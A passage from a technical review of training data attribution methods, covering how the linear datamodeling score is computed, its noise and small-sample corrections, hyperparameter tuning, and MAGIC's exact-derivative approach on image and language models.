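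| Method | Scores from one model | Scores from ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of hidden representations | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Hydra | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Influence function with EK-FAC | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |

Influence functions beat TRAK here, both with one model and with ten. The data differ from those in Park and colleagues' comparison, so the better approximation may not explain the whole reversal. But the reversal shows that influence functions do not always get the very low values reported in 2023.

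Curvature seems to matter a great deal. This fast version of Hydra follows the training run as SOURCE does but leaves out the Hessian, and its LDS is about a third of SOURCE's. TracIn also leaves out the Hessian. Averaging over ten models hardly improves the LDS of Hydra or TracIn, but it more than triples TRAK's. SOURCE with one model matches an influence function averaged over ten.

Bae and colleagues also tried the difference between average readouts, using 512 models trained on random halves, and got an LDS of 0.11. With that many models and about 6,000 training images, the earlier formula limits the LDS to about 0.28, even before accounting for seed noise. Scores calculated from retraining can therefore do worse than scores from gradients when the number of runs is small.

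In the tests with ten models, SOURCE had the highest LDS on every standard task except CIFAR-10. Its advantage was clearer when training violated the assumptions of the influence function. Bae and colleagues corrupted 30 per cent of the labels or target values in two data sets and trained the networks for only three passes, too few to finish training. SOURCE still scored highest, but influence functions scored below TracIn, which they had beaten on fully trained networks.

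The retrained models in this test stop training as early as the original did. A method that estimates only the local response of the trained weights doesn't match this retraining, so it scores lower even if its local estimate is accurate.

Two further tests trained models in two stages, for example first on photographs, cartoons and sketches and then on paintings. The methods had to estimate how the first stage's data had affected queries from the second. SOURCE can treat the stages as separate segments, but the influence function has no way to separate them, so Bae and colleagues had to calculate it as though both data sets had been available throughout. SOURCE with one model usually beat the other methods' averages over ten.

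### The fraction of data removed

Bae and colleagues also varied the size of the subsets. The ranking of the methods stayed much the same across sizes, with SOURCE ahead. But when each subset lacked only one example, the LDS of every method dropped sharply. Bae and colleagues attribute this to noise between training runs.

Linear models support that explanation. For linear and logistic regression, Bae and colleagues calculated the exact optimum for every subset, so there was no noise between runs. Without that noise, the LDS of influence functions rose as they removed fewer examples, and it was high for single removals, because the straight-line approximation is more accurate for small removals. In neural networks, random halves are easier to test because their effects are larger, not because the formula describes them better.

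The *dattri* benchmark shows the same contrast on one data set. Deng and colleagues trained classifiers on 5,000 MNIST digits and checked the scores against 5,000 leave-one-out models and against 50 models trained on random halves of the data. With logistic regression, influence functions did well on both checks. With a small neural network, no method did well on the leave-one-out check, but most kept a positive LDS, and TRAK averaged over 50 models had the highest. A reader who saw only the leave-one-out results for the network could have concluded that all the methods were useless.

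On three larger networks, which classified photographs, generated piano music and generated Shakespeare-style text, only TRAK got a clearly positive LDS. Most versions of the influence function ran out of time or memory. The benchmark included neither EK-FAC nor SOURCE, so this result concerns older implementations. Deng and colleagues also report each method's best result over several settings, which is somewhat optimistic for a user who can't retrain models to choose the settings.

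The small example shows that changing the fraction can change the right answer, as well as how hard it is to measure. When a single number is removed from all five, removing 2 has the largest effect. Among the ten subsets of three numbers, 20 matters most, because the average loss is 25.2 higher without it than with it, compared with 14.8 higher for 2. Removing 8 from the full set changes nothing, but here 8 looks slightly harmful, because subsets without it have an average loss 1.9 lower. These comparisons keep the subset size fixed, so another number always takes the place of the missing one.

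Park and colleagues tested whether TRAK depends on the subset fraction. They calculated its scores from models trained on half of CIFAR-2 and checked them on subsets with 75 per cent of the data. The scores still predicted the readouts, though somewhat less well, and queries with a high LDS at one fraction tended to have a high LDS at the other. This gives some reassurance about moderate changes in the fraction, but deleting twenty examples out of 50,000 is much further from the tested range.

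### Fine-tuned language models

Fine-tuning takes much less computation than pretraining, so LDS remains practical for some language models. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, used it on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. For each of four collections of instructions and responses, they fine-tuned a model on each of 100 random subsets and measured its loss on test examples. Every run started from the pretrained model, so the test covers only the fine-tuning data.

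Sun and colleagues' own method, AirRep, uses a text encoder, a network that converts each text into a list of 384 numbers, and predicts influence from the similarity between these lists. They first fine-tuned the 0.5-billion-parameter model 10,000 times, each time on 1,000 examples. They then trained the encoder to predict which of two subsets would give the lower loss on a query, leaving out pairs whose results were too close to trust. This training objective is almost the same as LDS, but the test data were new.

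For the 0.5-billion-parameter model, the table compares AirRep with TracIn, LoGra (an influence function that compresses the gradients) and two measures of text similarity.

| Method | FLAN | Alpaca | Tulu | SafeRLHF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| LoGra | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Word overlap (TF-IDF) | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
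| Encoder before AirRep training | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| AirRep | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.26 |

AirRep has the highest average, but its lead over LoGra comes almost entirely from Alpaca and SafeRLHF. On SafeRLHF, the untrained encoder does as well as LoGra, although it is nearly useless on the other three collections. SafeRLHF contains both safe and unsafe responses, and random subsets differ in their mixture of the two. A method may therefore be able to predict much of the variation by recognising the type of response, without identifying which examples of that type mattered. If so, a method could get the same LDS on two collections by identifying influential examples in one and only distinguishing broad types of example in the other.

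AirRep also treats groups differently from the other methods, which add up the scores of individual examples. It gives more weight to the examples most closely related to the query, whether positively or negatively. With a plain average, its mean LDS was 0.20, only slightly above LoGra's 0.18. The weighting raised it to 0.26. Adding the same weighting to LoGra made little difference, so the gain seems to depend on training the encoder and the weighting together.

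Sun and colleagues trained their encoder on results from the smallest model and reused it for the larger ones. On FLAN, it predicted fine-tuning results about as well as the best gradient methods, even for the 7-billion-parameter model. This suggests that subsets that help a small model often also help a larger one from the same family.

### Wrong scores with a high LDS

Like any rank correlation, LDS doesn't test whether the scores have the right size. In the small example, the scores predict a loss of 9 + 12 = 21 for the subset 6, 8 and 20, about half the measured 40.1, but the LDS is still 0.9.

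A high LDS doesn't guarantee that the scores have the right signs either. When all the subsets are the same size, subtracting the same number from every score lowers every sum by the same amount, so the order of the sums doesn't change. Even with a perfect LDS, a developer who deleted every example with a negative score could therefore delete helpful data. Subsets of different sizes would reveal the error, because the shift in each sum would depend on the size of the subset.

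A rare but large effect has little weight in the test. Suppose we add one example with an effect of 0.05 to the earlier 50,000 examples, whose single effects have a standard deviation of 0.001. The added example is missing from about half the subsets, but it accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation between them. A method that gave it a score of zero but predicted all the other effects perfectly would still reach a correlation of about 0.98, while a method that found only this example would reach about 0.2. The second method could still be more useful for tracing the cause of one faulty output.

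Near-copies are harder still. Suppose a model keeps an unwanted behaviour as long as at least one of ten near-identical examples remains in the data. About 1 in 1,000 random halves leaves out all ten, so there is a 91 per cent chance that none of 100 subsets does. In that case, the behaviour appears in every retrained model. Deleting all ten examples would remove the behaviour, but giving them high scores would slightly lower the LDS, because their scores would change the sums without any matching change in the readout.

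## Errors in the linear datamodeling score and how to correct them

A low LDS can result from errors in the test as well as from poor influence scores. Vary and colleagues identify three sources of error. The retrained models vary with the seed, the attribution method may be partly random, and using only a few subsets biases the Spearman correlation. All three tend to pull the LDS towards zero. Evaluators usually respond by training more models, but they can also estimate each error and correct for it.

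### How seed noise lowers the score

LDS is meant to use the exact average readout for each subset. An average over R runs still contains an error, with 1/R of the variance of a single run's error. These errors are unrelated to the influence scores, so on average they don't change the covariance between predictions and readouts. They do increase the variance of the readouts, which makes the correlation smaller:

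measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

Here λ is the variance across seeds divided by the variance of the average readouts across subsets. Charles Spearman described this effect, called attenuation, in 1904. Adding subsets does not reduce attenuation, because the formula depends only on λ and the number of seeds.

Vary and colleagues estimated λ for three models and took the median over queries. The table shows the correlation that would be observed at those values if the true Pearson correlation were 0.50.

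| Data and model | λ | One seed | Five seeds | Twenty seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 3.43 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| QNLI, BERT | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| WikiText-2 (Wikipedia text), GPT-2 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

On CIFAR-10, changing the seed moves the readout nearly twice as much as changing which half of the data the model is trained on. Removing a random half of the data has a larger effect than removing a single example, but that effect can still be smaller than the noise.

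Attenuation also distorts comparisons between data sets. Park and colleagues reported an LDS for TRAK of 0.271 on CIFAR-10 and 0.416 on QNLI, with five seeds per subset. Vary and colleagues trained their ResNet-9 and BERT models the same way. If the median λ applied to every query, removing the seed noise would raise the reported scores to about 0.35 and 0.42. About half of the apparent difference between the data sets would then come from the noisier training on CIFAR-10.

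Comparing methods on the same retrained models is safer. For a given query, seed noise shrinks every method's expected correlation by the same factor, so it rarely changes which method scores higher. But it also shrinks the differences between their scores, which makes the methods harder to tell apart.

### Correcting for noise with two seeds

With a fixed number of training runs, more seeds per subset means fewer subsets. Five hundred runs can cover 100 subsets with five seeds each, which leaves more attenuation, or 25 subsets with twenty seeds each, which makes the correlation less precise. Vary and colleagues prove that, with the best split between seeds and subsets, the error bound for simple averaging is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of runs. With their correction, it is inversely proportional to the square root. Halving the bound therefore takes eight times as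 many runs with averaging and four times as many with the correction.

The correction measures the noise from the disagreement between runs on the same subset. Suppose an evaluator trains two models on each of four subsets and gets these made-up readouts:

| Subset | Predicted readout | First run | Second run | Average | Variance between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | −6 | −2 | −4 | 8 |
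| B | −1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1 | −5 | 1 | −2 | 18 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 8 |

The algorithm then works as follows for each query.

1. Average the R readouts for each subset.
2. For each subset, add up the squared deviations of its readouts from their average and divide by R − 1. This gives the last column.
3. Average these variances over the subsets to estimate the noise variance, here 9.
4. Calculate the variance of the averaged readouts across subsets, here 13.33. Averaging two runs leaves half of the noise variance in this number, so subtract 4.5. The remaining 8.83 estimates the signal variance.
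5. Calculate the variance of the predictions and their covariance with the averaged readouts. Both are 6.67 here.
6. If the estimated signal variance or the variance of the predictions is zero or negative, return a correlation of zero. Otherwise, divide the covariance by the square root of their product, and cut off any result above 1 or below −1.

The corrected correlation is 6.67/√(8.83 × 6.67), or 0.87. Without step 4 it would be 0.71. Four subsets are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the calculation is the same for 400.

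This is a Pearson correlation, whereas LDS uses Spearman. If the predictions and average readouts follow a joint normal distribution, the two are related by

Spearman = (6/π) × arcsin(Pearson/2)

A Pearson correlation of 0.50, for example, becomes a Spearman correlation of 0.48.

An evaluator may also want an attenuated score that is comparable with published five-seed results. The algorithm's estimates give λ, which is 9/8.83, or about 1.02, in the example. Dividing the corrected correlation by √(1 + 1.02/5) gives 0.79, the expected value with five seeds. Vary and colleagues tested this reconstruction on their three models, using two seeds per subset and checking the result against separate runs. It took between 2.1 and 5.2 times fewer training runs than averaging five seeds to reach the same accuracy.

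When the target was instead the score without seed noise, the correction helped most on CIFAR-10, where corrected estimates from two seeds had substantially less bias than uncorrected estimates from twenty.

### Noise in the influence scores

Influence scores can vary too. They depend on the particular trained model from which the method computes them, TRAK projects gradients at random, and EK-FAC estimates curvature from randomly sampled labels. If c is the ratio of noise to signal in the summed scores, averaging the scores from E models gives a correlation of about

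correlation without score noise / √(1 + c/E)

The formula has the same form as the one for seed noise, but the two kinds of noise should be treated differently. Seed noise in the retrained models is a measurement error, so an evaluator should remove it. Noise in the scores is a weakness of the method, and the LDS for a single model correctly includes it because a developer who computes scores from one model has to use those noisy scores.

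The formula is useful for forecasting what a larger ensemble would achieve. To estimate c, Vary and colleagues subtract one model's predictions from another's. The signal cancels, and half the variance of the difference is the noise variance. An LDS measured with K models then gives a forecast for E models:

correlation with E models = correlation with K models × √((1 + c/K) / (1 + c/E))

Forecasts made using two models came within 0.008 of the measured LDS on CIFAR-10 and QNLI and within 0.005 on WikiText-2. The exception was TRAK on CIFAR-10, whose scores were so noisy that forecasting took five models. An evaluator can therefore find out whether a large ensemble is worthwhile before training it.

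The formula, applied to the earlier FashionMNIST results of Bae and colleagues, implies a c of about 1.6 for EK-FAC influence functions and a limit of about 0.48 on their LDS, no matter how many models are in the ensemble. For TracIn, c is only about 0.1, so noise in the scores can't explain its low LDS.

Ensembles do not always require many complete training runs. Park and colleagues tested TRAK on CIFAR-10 and got an LDS of 0.355 with 100 separately trained models, 0.350 with ten checkpoints from each of ten models, and 0.329 with twenty checkpoints from each of five models. *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution* (Deng, 2024) proposes two other substitutes. One creates variants of a model with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, and the other creates them with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. These reduced training time by up to 80 per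 cent, with accuracy similar to that of fully independent models.

Published LDS values for the same method can differ simply because papers average the method's scores over different numbers of models. *Daunce* (2025) reports LDS from 2,000 random halves of the data, many more than the usual 100, but computes every method's scores from a single model, which leaves out TRAK's averaging. Its TRAK results are therefore for a weaker version of the method than the one Park and colleagues recommend.

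### Bias from too few subsets

The third error comes from calculating ranks within a small sample. It involves another rank correlation, Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of subsets that the predictions and readouts put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. When there are no ties, the expected value of the Spearman correlation from M subsets is

((M − 2) × true Spearman + 3 × true Kendall) / (M + 1)

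The expected Spearman correlation in a finite sample of subsets is a weighted average of the true Spearman correlation and Kendall's τ. A subset's rank comes from comparing it with each of the others. Some terms in the Spearman formula compare both its prediction and its readout with those of the same other subset, and those terms measure Kendall's τ instead. Kendall's τ has 60 per cent of the weight with four subsets and about 3 per cent with 100.

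For jointly normal data with a Pearson correlation of 0.5, the true Spearman correlation is 0.48 and Kendall's τ is 0.33. The Spearman correlation estimated from four subsets is therefore too low by about 0.09 on average, and the estimate from 100 subsets is too low by about 0.004.

Vary and colleagues remove the bias with an estimator that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1948:

((M + 1) × sample Spearman − 3 × sample Kendall) / (M − 2)

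In the four-subset example, the predictions and averages order one of the six pairs differently. The sample Spearman is 0.8 and the sample Kendall 0.67, so the estimator gives (5 × 0.8 − 2)/2 = 1, although the ranking isn't perfect. The estimator is correct only on average, so a single estimate from so few subsets can be far off. LDS averages over many queries, which reduces random errors but not the bias of the ordinary formula, so the bias dominated in these experiments.

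The researchers tested the estimator on TRAK's scores for CIFAR-10 with 2,000 queries, using the LDS from 300 subsets as the reference. With 32 subsets, the estimator was as accurate as the ordinary Spearman correlation was with 96. With only four, its typical error was 3.2 per cent of the reference value. However, the researchers retrained 40 models per subset, so even the four-subset result required 160 training runs. Further tests on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, with five seeds per subset, showed similar gains for TRAK, EK-FAC and SOURCE.

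### Assumptions and limits

The noise correction assumes that the retraining runs use seeds independent of each other and of the randomness in the attribution method. Evaluators can easily arrange this, but the WikiText-2 experiment uses the same seeds for every subset. If a seed shifts the results for all subsets equally, the correlation does not change, and Vary and colleagues remove this shift before estimating the noise. Other dependence between the subsets may remain, and their error bounds do not cover it.

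The conversion from Pearson to Spearman assumes a joint normal distribution. Across 220 combinations of data set, method, number of seeds and ensemble size, the average difference between the two correlations stayed within 0.006 of what a normal distribution predicts. The data were not exactly normal, and averaging more seeds brought them closer to normal on CIFAR-10 but further from it on WikiText-2. The conversion is a good approximation in these cases, but evaluators would need to check it again for a readout with a very different distribution, such as one that is nearly always 0 or 1.

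When a query is very noisy (large λ), the estimated signal variance is a small difference between two larger numbers, and dividing by it can greatly exaggerate a correlation. In their experiments, the researchers therefore kept this estimate from falling below a quarter of the variance of the averaged readouts. With this limit, the correction can at most double a correlation, but some attenuation remains when λ/R is above 3.

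All the models were small by current standards. The largest, GPT-2, has 124 million parameters, and Vary and colleagues only fine-tuned it. Even with a two- to fivefold saving, pretraining a large language model for this check is still infeasible.

The corrections also don't change what LDS measures, which *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) describes as how useful additive scores are for prediction. Suppose a model learns a behaviour only if its training data include one of the examples A and B and one of C and D. Of the six possible pairs, all but AB and CD produce the behaviour. Whatever scores the four examples have, the average sum is the same for the pairs that produce the behaviour as for those that don't, so the Pearson correlation is always zero. More seeds, more subsets or better estimators cannot change this result, because the problem is caused by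 adding up the scores.

### Sharing retrained models

Evaluators can save far more by reusing published results, such as those released with *dattri*, instead of retraining. Vary and colleagues have published three collections of subsets and readouts, which they call banks. The CIFAR-10 bank covers 300 subsets with 40 seeds per subset, and the QNLI and WikiText-2 banks each cover 400 subsets with 20 seeds per subset. Together, the three banks represent 28,000 training runs.

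In *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) computed LDS from an older bank of subsets and losses. The bank was published with Kronfluence, a software package for influence functions, and came from 100 random halves of WikiText-2. They used it to measure how much accuracy is lost when their method, EOGP, compresses the gradient of each training example so that developers can store it and reuse it for later queries. An uncompressed GPT-2 gradient takes 162 megabytes. With 96 kilobytes per example, EOGP had a higher LDS than any other compression method they tested, even when those methods had 16 times as much storage.

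A shared bank makes this kind of comparison fairer, because every method is scored on the same subsets with the same seed noise. But all the results then depend on the same 100 subsets, and a method may score well on them by chance. Heo and colleagues estimated this uncertainty by resampling the subsets 1,000 times. A bank is also more useful if it contains the readout from every run, because averages alone aren't enough for the noise correction.

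### Tuning on the models that grade the method

Attribution methods have settings, such as the amount of damping or the number of dimensions to which they compress the gradients. If researchers choose the settings that maximise LDS on a bank and then report the LDS on that same bank, the reported score is too high. Suppose 20 settings are equally good and the measured LDS of each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The highest of the 20 measured scores will then exceed the true value by about 0.019 on average. In practice the errors are correlated, since all the settings are tested on the same subsets, so the excess is probably smaller. It could still change which of two closely matched methods scores higher.

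LDS can also influence how a method is designed. In theory, TRAK's curvature matrix should include a weighting term, but Park and colleagues left it out because including it lowered the LDS on CIFAR-2 from 0.499 to 0.403. They tested TRAK mainly on CIFAR-2 while designing it, and later included CIFAR-2 in their comparison with other methods. TRAK also did well on ImageNet and QNLI, so this choice is unlikely to explain all of its advantage.

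Researchers can avoid the problem by tuning on some data and testing on the rest. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) uses 523 text sequences to learn how much weight to give each group of a model's parameters, and a different 487 as queries for LDS. If the tuning itself uses retrained models, tuning and testing need separate training subsets as well as separate queries, because each retrained model is evaluated on all the queries and noise from its training run affects those results together. A bank of 300 subsets could provide 100 for tuning and 200 for the final test.

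A developer who can't retrain models can't tune settings this way, and poor settings can matter more than the choice of method. In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) varied the settings of several methods and measured LDS with 50 retrained models per experiment, reusing some of the models published with *dattri*. Raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS of one version of the influence function. The best settings also differed between data sets. Scores computed from a model after five passes through the data were best for a small network on MNIST but poor for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-2.

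Park and colleagues found that TRAK's LDS eventually falls as TRAK keeps more dimensions of the gradients, even though more dimensions preserve more information. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to insufficient damping. Once they tuned the damping, more dimensions gave a higher LDS.

They also propose a way to choose the damping without retraining. If C is the curvature matrix, δ the damping and g the query gradient, they calculate

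tₖ = g × (C + δI)⁻ᵏ × C × g

for k = 1, 2 and 3, and then the indicator t₂ / √(t₁ × t₃). This is the cosine of the angle between two rescaled versions of the query gradient, one of which gives much more weight to directions of low curvature. When the damping is very large, it swamps the differences in curvature and the indicator approaches 1. With little damping, directions of very low curvature can dominate one version, and the indicator is lower. The procedure averages the indicator over a set of queries and picks the damping that brings it closest to 0.5.

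Wang and colleagues tested this in six experiments, with models ranging from logistic regression to a network that generates music. The chosen damping gave a much higher LDS than no damping, and in many cases it was close to the best value. Choosing the damping from a fixed percentile of the curvatures did not work consistently. They chose 0.5 because it worked in all six experiments, not because the theory singles it out. Values of 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well, and 0.5 still needs to be tested on other models and data. The procedure covers only damping, so a developer still has to choose the checkpoint and the number of gradient dimensions without a comparable guide.

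## Retraining with all randomness fixed

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) usually averages over seeds, because chance affects every retrained model. Ilyas and Engstrom instead keep the initial weights, the data order and every other random choice the same, so a retrained model can differ from the original only because its training data changed. They call this single-model attribution and designed MAGIC to predict its results.

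### Reducible and irreducible error

For any altered training set, the expected error of a prediction splits into two parts:

average of (prediction − readout)² = (prediction − average readout)² + average of (readout − average readout)²

The averages are over seeds. Ilyas and Engstrom call the first term on the right reducible error, because a better method can shrink it. The second term is irreducible error, the variance between training runs, which doesn't depend on what the method predicts.

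Suppose four seeds give losses of 1.8, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.2 on a query, and a method predicts 2.1. The average loss is 2.0, so the reducible error is 0.01 and the irreducible error, which even a perfect method would have, is 0.02. If the evaluator always uses the first seed, the loss is always 1.8, so the irreducible error is zero. The prediction of 2.1 now has an error of 0.09, all of which a better method could remove.

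The readout can still be hard to predict when the seed is fixed. If leaving out a few images changes the course of training, the readout can vary as much between altered data sets as it would between seeds. This variation now counts as reducible error, even though no simple method could predict it.

Without seed noise, evaluators need only one run per subset to measure the effect of removing as little as 1 per cent of the data. They can also plot each predicted loss directly against the measured loss.

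### Carrying the derivative back through training

MAGIC gives every training example a weight of 1 and calculates the derivative of the readout with respect to each weight. Removing an example changes its weight from 1 to 0, so its influence score is minus this derivative.

The calculation starts at the end of training with the query gradient, which gives the effect of the final parameters on the readout. It then works back one step at a time. At each step, it multiplies the effect of the batch examples' weights on the updated parameters by the effect of those parameters on the final readout. It also computes how the parameters before the update affected the readout, for use at the previous step. An example's derivative is the sum of its contributions from all the steps.

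The model that guesses the mean of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 20 is a simple example of the arithmetic. With a step size of 0.5, its guess goes from 0 to 4, then 6, then 7, where training stops. The query loss is (7 − 5)² = 4. The table follows the weight of the number 8 backwards through these steps.

| Step | Guess before and after | Effect of the weight on the guess | Effect of the guess on the final loss | Product |
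|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6, 7 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 4, 6 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0, 4 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |

The effect of the guess halves with each step back, because each training step halves any difference in the guess. The products add up to 2.4, so MAGIC predicts that removing the 8 lowers the loss by that amount. Retraining with the 8's weight set to zero gives a final guess of 6.27 and lowers the loss by 2.38. The ordinary influence function, which uses only the final guess, predicts a fall of 0.8.

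In an earlier example, training averaged over the four remaining numbers, and removing the 8 had no effect. Here the 8 stays in the batch with a weight of zero, so each step covers 40 per cent of the remaining distance to 8 instead of 50 per cent. Quirke and colleagues also set the loss weights of removed examples to zero in their *Bergson* library, because this leaves the data order and the composition of every batch unchanged.

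Working backwards requires the model's state at every step, but saving every state takes too much space for a large model. MAGIC therefore uses REPLAY, an algorithm from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025). REPLAY saves a few states and recreates the others by repeating parts of the training run, which works only if training is exactly repeatable. It divides the run into segments and keeps subdividing them until a segment fits in memory. With ten segments at each level, a run of 1,000 steps requires about 30 stored states and about four times the computation of ordinary training, before counting the derivatives. *Bergson* also offers a version that saves more states and repeats less training. For 10,000 steps, it would store on the order of 100 states.

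### Making training smooth

The derivative describes the effect of a very small change in an example's weight. It predicts the effect of removing the example only if the readout responds smoothly, so that doubling a small change in the weight roughly doubles the effect. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that if training isn't smooth, no method that adds up scores can predict the readout well.

Many standard training routines fail this condition. Engstrom and colleagues found that the derivatives of such routines were often infinite and generally unhelpful. They devised a smoothness test that uses three training runs: one on the original data, one with a small random change to the data, and one with twice that change. For each parameter, the test checks whether the first and second halves of the change moved it in the same direction. It then averages the agreement across parameters, giving more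 weight to those that moved further, to produce a score from −1 to 1.

They used the test to compare versions of a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. Moving batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, from after each activation function to before it and scaling down the network's final output were both crucial for smoothness. The network's width and the batch size also mattered. The smoothest versions were almost as accurate as the most accurate ones.

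Language models need a change to Adam, the usual training algorithm. Adam divides each parameter's step by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients. The slope of a square root becomes infinite at zero, so a parameter with tiny gradients can make the derivative become extremely large. Ilyas and Engstrom add a small constant inside the square root. They used 0.000001 for the language model Gemma-2B, which keeps the slope from exceeding 500.

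They also found that a few hundred steps of ordinary training can be enough to make the rest of the run smooth. MAGIC then treats the resulting weights as the starting point, so it can't measure what the data contributed during those first steps.

### Accuracy at different removal fractions

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC on a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText, and Gemma-2B fine-tuned on about 300,000 instructions and responses. For the ResNet-9, they removed random 1 per cent subsets of the training data and predicted the loss on 50 test images. MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the better of TRAK and EK-FAC. For Gemma-2B, they used 32 multiple-choice exam questions as queries. MAGIC's LDS was 0.97, and the other two methods did no better than chance.

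MAGIC's derivative is exact apart from rounding, so these results mainly show that smooth training responds almost linearly to the removal of small amounts of data. The test also puts TRAK at a disadvantage, because TRAK estimates a typical effect and this test measures effects in a single run.

MAGIC becomes less accurate as more data are removed, because the loss does not change linearly. In Ilyas and Engstrom's tests, accuracy fell slightly at first and more clearly when they removed 20 per cent of the data. In the small example, removing one number also removes 20 per cent of the data. MAGIC predicts that removing the number 20 lowers the loss by 10.8, which is impossible because the loss is only 4. Retraining without that number lowers the loss by 2.8.

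How fast LDS falls as more data is removed depends on the training run. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, including Ilyas, measured this in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), with 300 fixed-seed retrainings at each fraction. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, MAGIC's LDS, averaged over ten seeds, was 0.91 with 1 per cent of the data removed and 0.78 with 5 per cent. For a 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on short stories, it was above 0.99 at both fractions. That fine-tuning took only 256 steps at a very low learning rate, so the model probably moved too little for the curve to matter.

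### A replication on GPT-2

Quirke and colleagues reimplemented MAGIC and repeated the GPT-2 experiment. They used the published settings except for the batch size, which Ilyas and Engstrom had not specified, and the constant in Adam's square root. They retrained 400 models and measured the loss on 50 queries. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals from resampling the retrained models.

| Method | Spearman (LDS) | Pearson |
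|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 ± 0.005 | 0.979 ± 0.006 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 ± 0.039 | 0.431 ± 0.048 |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 ± 0.015 | 0.295 ± 0.016 |
| TrackStar | 0.184 ± 0.015 | 0.206 ± 0.015 |

Methods that follow the training run more closely rank higher, and the two that use only the final model rank lowest. The large gap between MAGIC and SOURCE suggests that much of the effect of removing data in one run depends on details that SOURCE's approximation leaves out.

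### Two scores for EK-FAC

Vary and colleagues also tested EK-FAC on GPT-2 and WikiText and got an LDS of 0.464, far above the other test's 0.257. The two tests use the same model and nearly the same data but differ in most other ways.

| | Quirke and colleagues | Vary and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Measured readout | One run with a fixed seed | Average of five seeds |
| Models used for EK-FAC scores | Apparently one | Ten |
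| Data left out of each run | Not stated | A random half |
| Learning rate | Rises to 0.0008, then falls | 0.00003 throughout |
| Batch size | 64 | 8 |
| Passes through the data | 4 | 3 |
| Queries | 50 | 481 |

Vary and colleagues' formulas give a rough estimate of how much averaging raises the score. With their noise estimate for this data set, using one seed per subset instead of five would lower the expected score from 0.464 to about 0.41. Also computing EK-FAC's scores from one model instead of ten would lower it further, to about 0.27 if those scores were as noisy as the earlier FashionMNIST results implied.

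That would explain nearly the whole gap, but the close match may be a coincidence. The FashionMNIST networks started from different random weights, whereas every GPT-2 run starts from the same pretrained model, so the GPT-2 scores are probably less noisy. The learning rate may explain some of the gap instead. The step sizes in Quirke and colleagues' test add up to about 0.12 over the run, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 in the other test. EK-FAC uses only the final model, so it should do worse when training changes the model more.

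MAGIC's 0.983 isn't directly comparable with 0.464 either. With the same noise estimate, even a perfect prediction of how one run responds to removing random halves of the training data would have a correlation of only about 0.85 with the average response across runs.

### Long training runs

MAGIC requires the developer to control the whole training run, which means making it repeatable, saving its states and often changing the training routine to make it smooth. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tested whether this is practical when a language model learns a new skill from scratch. They trained models with 86 million and 152 million parameters on equal amounts of web text and synthetic arithmetic. The training data included problems that multiply and then add. The queries reversed the order, as in "take 7, add 45 and multiply by 3".

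MAGIC broke down when applied to a full run of the smaller model. The derivative grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent with each step back. Over 30,518 steps, steady growth at that rate would multiply it by more than 10⁵², but single-precision arithmetic can only hold numbers up to about 3 × 10³⁸. Of the final scores, 44.7 per cent were not finite numbers. Because the calculation runs backwards through training, this kind of overflow affects data from early in the run.

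Lee and colleagues then limited the size of the derivative during the backward pass. This made all the scores finite, but their LDS was only 0.22 with one seed and 0.17 with another. Each value comes from 12 retrained models, which is too few to tell a moderate correlation from none, though a true LDS above 0.9 would be very unlikely to give results this low. Limiting the derivative also makes it inexact. They also tried stronger damping in the training algorithm, but the model then solved none of the 200 test problems, down from 189.

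MAGIC worked much better over short stretches. For the larger model, Lee and colleagues took four checkpoints from before, during and after the model learned the skill, and trained for 100 more steps from each. They retrained each stretch 48 times, leaving out 1 per cent of the new data each time. The LDS was at least 0.99 in three stretches and 0.86 in the one where the skill first appeared. Multiplying the gradients at a single checkpoint, without following the training steps, gave an LDS near zero on the same retrained models.

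For the smaller model, the LDS fell to −0.08 in a stretch of 400 steps and to 0.08 with smaller batches. Smaller batches also meant more steps, so the experiment can't separate the effect of batch size from that of step count. MAGIC still had an LDS of 0.91 on Chen and colleagues' ResNet-9, which trained for 2,000 steps, so the number of steps alone doesn't set the limit. That network had smooth components throughout, which may be why its derivatives stayed usable for longer.

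Short stretches leave most of the training data without a score. They can show which examples mattered while a model was learning something, but not how data from thousands of steps earlier affected the model.

### Scores for one run only

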